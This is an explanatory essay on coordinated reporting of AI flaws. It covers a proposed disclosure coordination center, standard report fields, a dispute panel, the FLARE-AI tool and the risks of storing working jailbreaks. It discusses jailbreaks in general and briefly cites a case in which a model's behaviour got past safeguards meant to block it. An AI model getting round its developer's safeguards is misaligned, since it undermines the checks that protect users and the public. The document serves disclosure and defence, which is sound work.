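*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center, a coordinator for AI flaws similar to CERT/CC. The center would receive reports on a standard form, pass them to every affected developer and host, and set the publication date. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed their testing rules in good faith.

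The standard form has fields for the system's name, the time of the test, instructions for reproducing the problem and, for harmful answers, how often they appear. These details matter because AI models are less predictable than ordinary programs. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss an occasional message, so reporting one mistake is of little use, but a simple method for getting past it repeatedly is a serious finding. A developer can also change a hosted model without telling users. After a repair, outsiders cannot repeat the original test, so a dated record may be their only proof that the jailbreak worked.

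Cattell and colleagues also propose an independent panel to settle disputes. Developers would first publish what each model is for and what it should not do, and the panel would judge a report against that description. Such a panel could have helped in the Fable case, where Anthropic considered the behaviour routine defensive work even though its own safeguards were supposed to block it. The panel would be slower to help if a new model's developer had not anticipated the behaviour, although under the proposal it could consider common unplanned uses.

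In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a first step towards the clearinghouse they want, which would also grade reports, reward finders and publish how long each developer took to respond. FLARE-AI is still at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends.

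CERT/CC would also need help with the most dangerous reports. Its experience is in computer security, so biologists would have to judge whether a jailbroken model had given useful advice on a pathogen. A central collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and a single theft could expose many models. CERT/CC could reduce this risk by deleting full prompts once the developers had received them and keeping only the date, the severity and the result of the repair.

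When a jailbreak works on both hosted and open-weight models, developers of the hosted models can prepare a filter during an embargo, but private copies of the open-weight model will stay vulnerable after the embargo ends. A coordinator could still publish which models failed and how quickly their developers responded, but it would have to keep the working prompt secret long after the hosted models were repaired.
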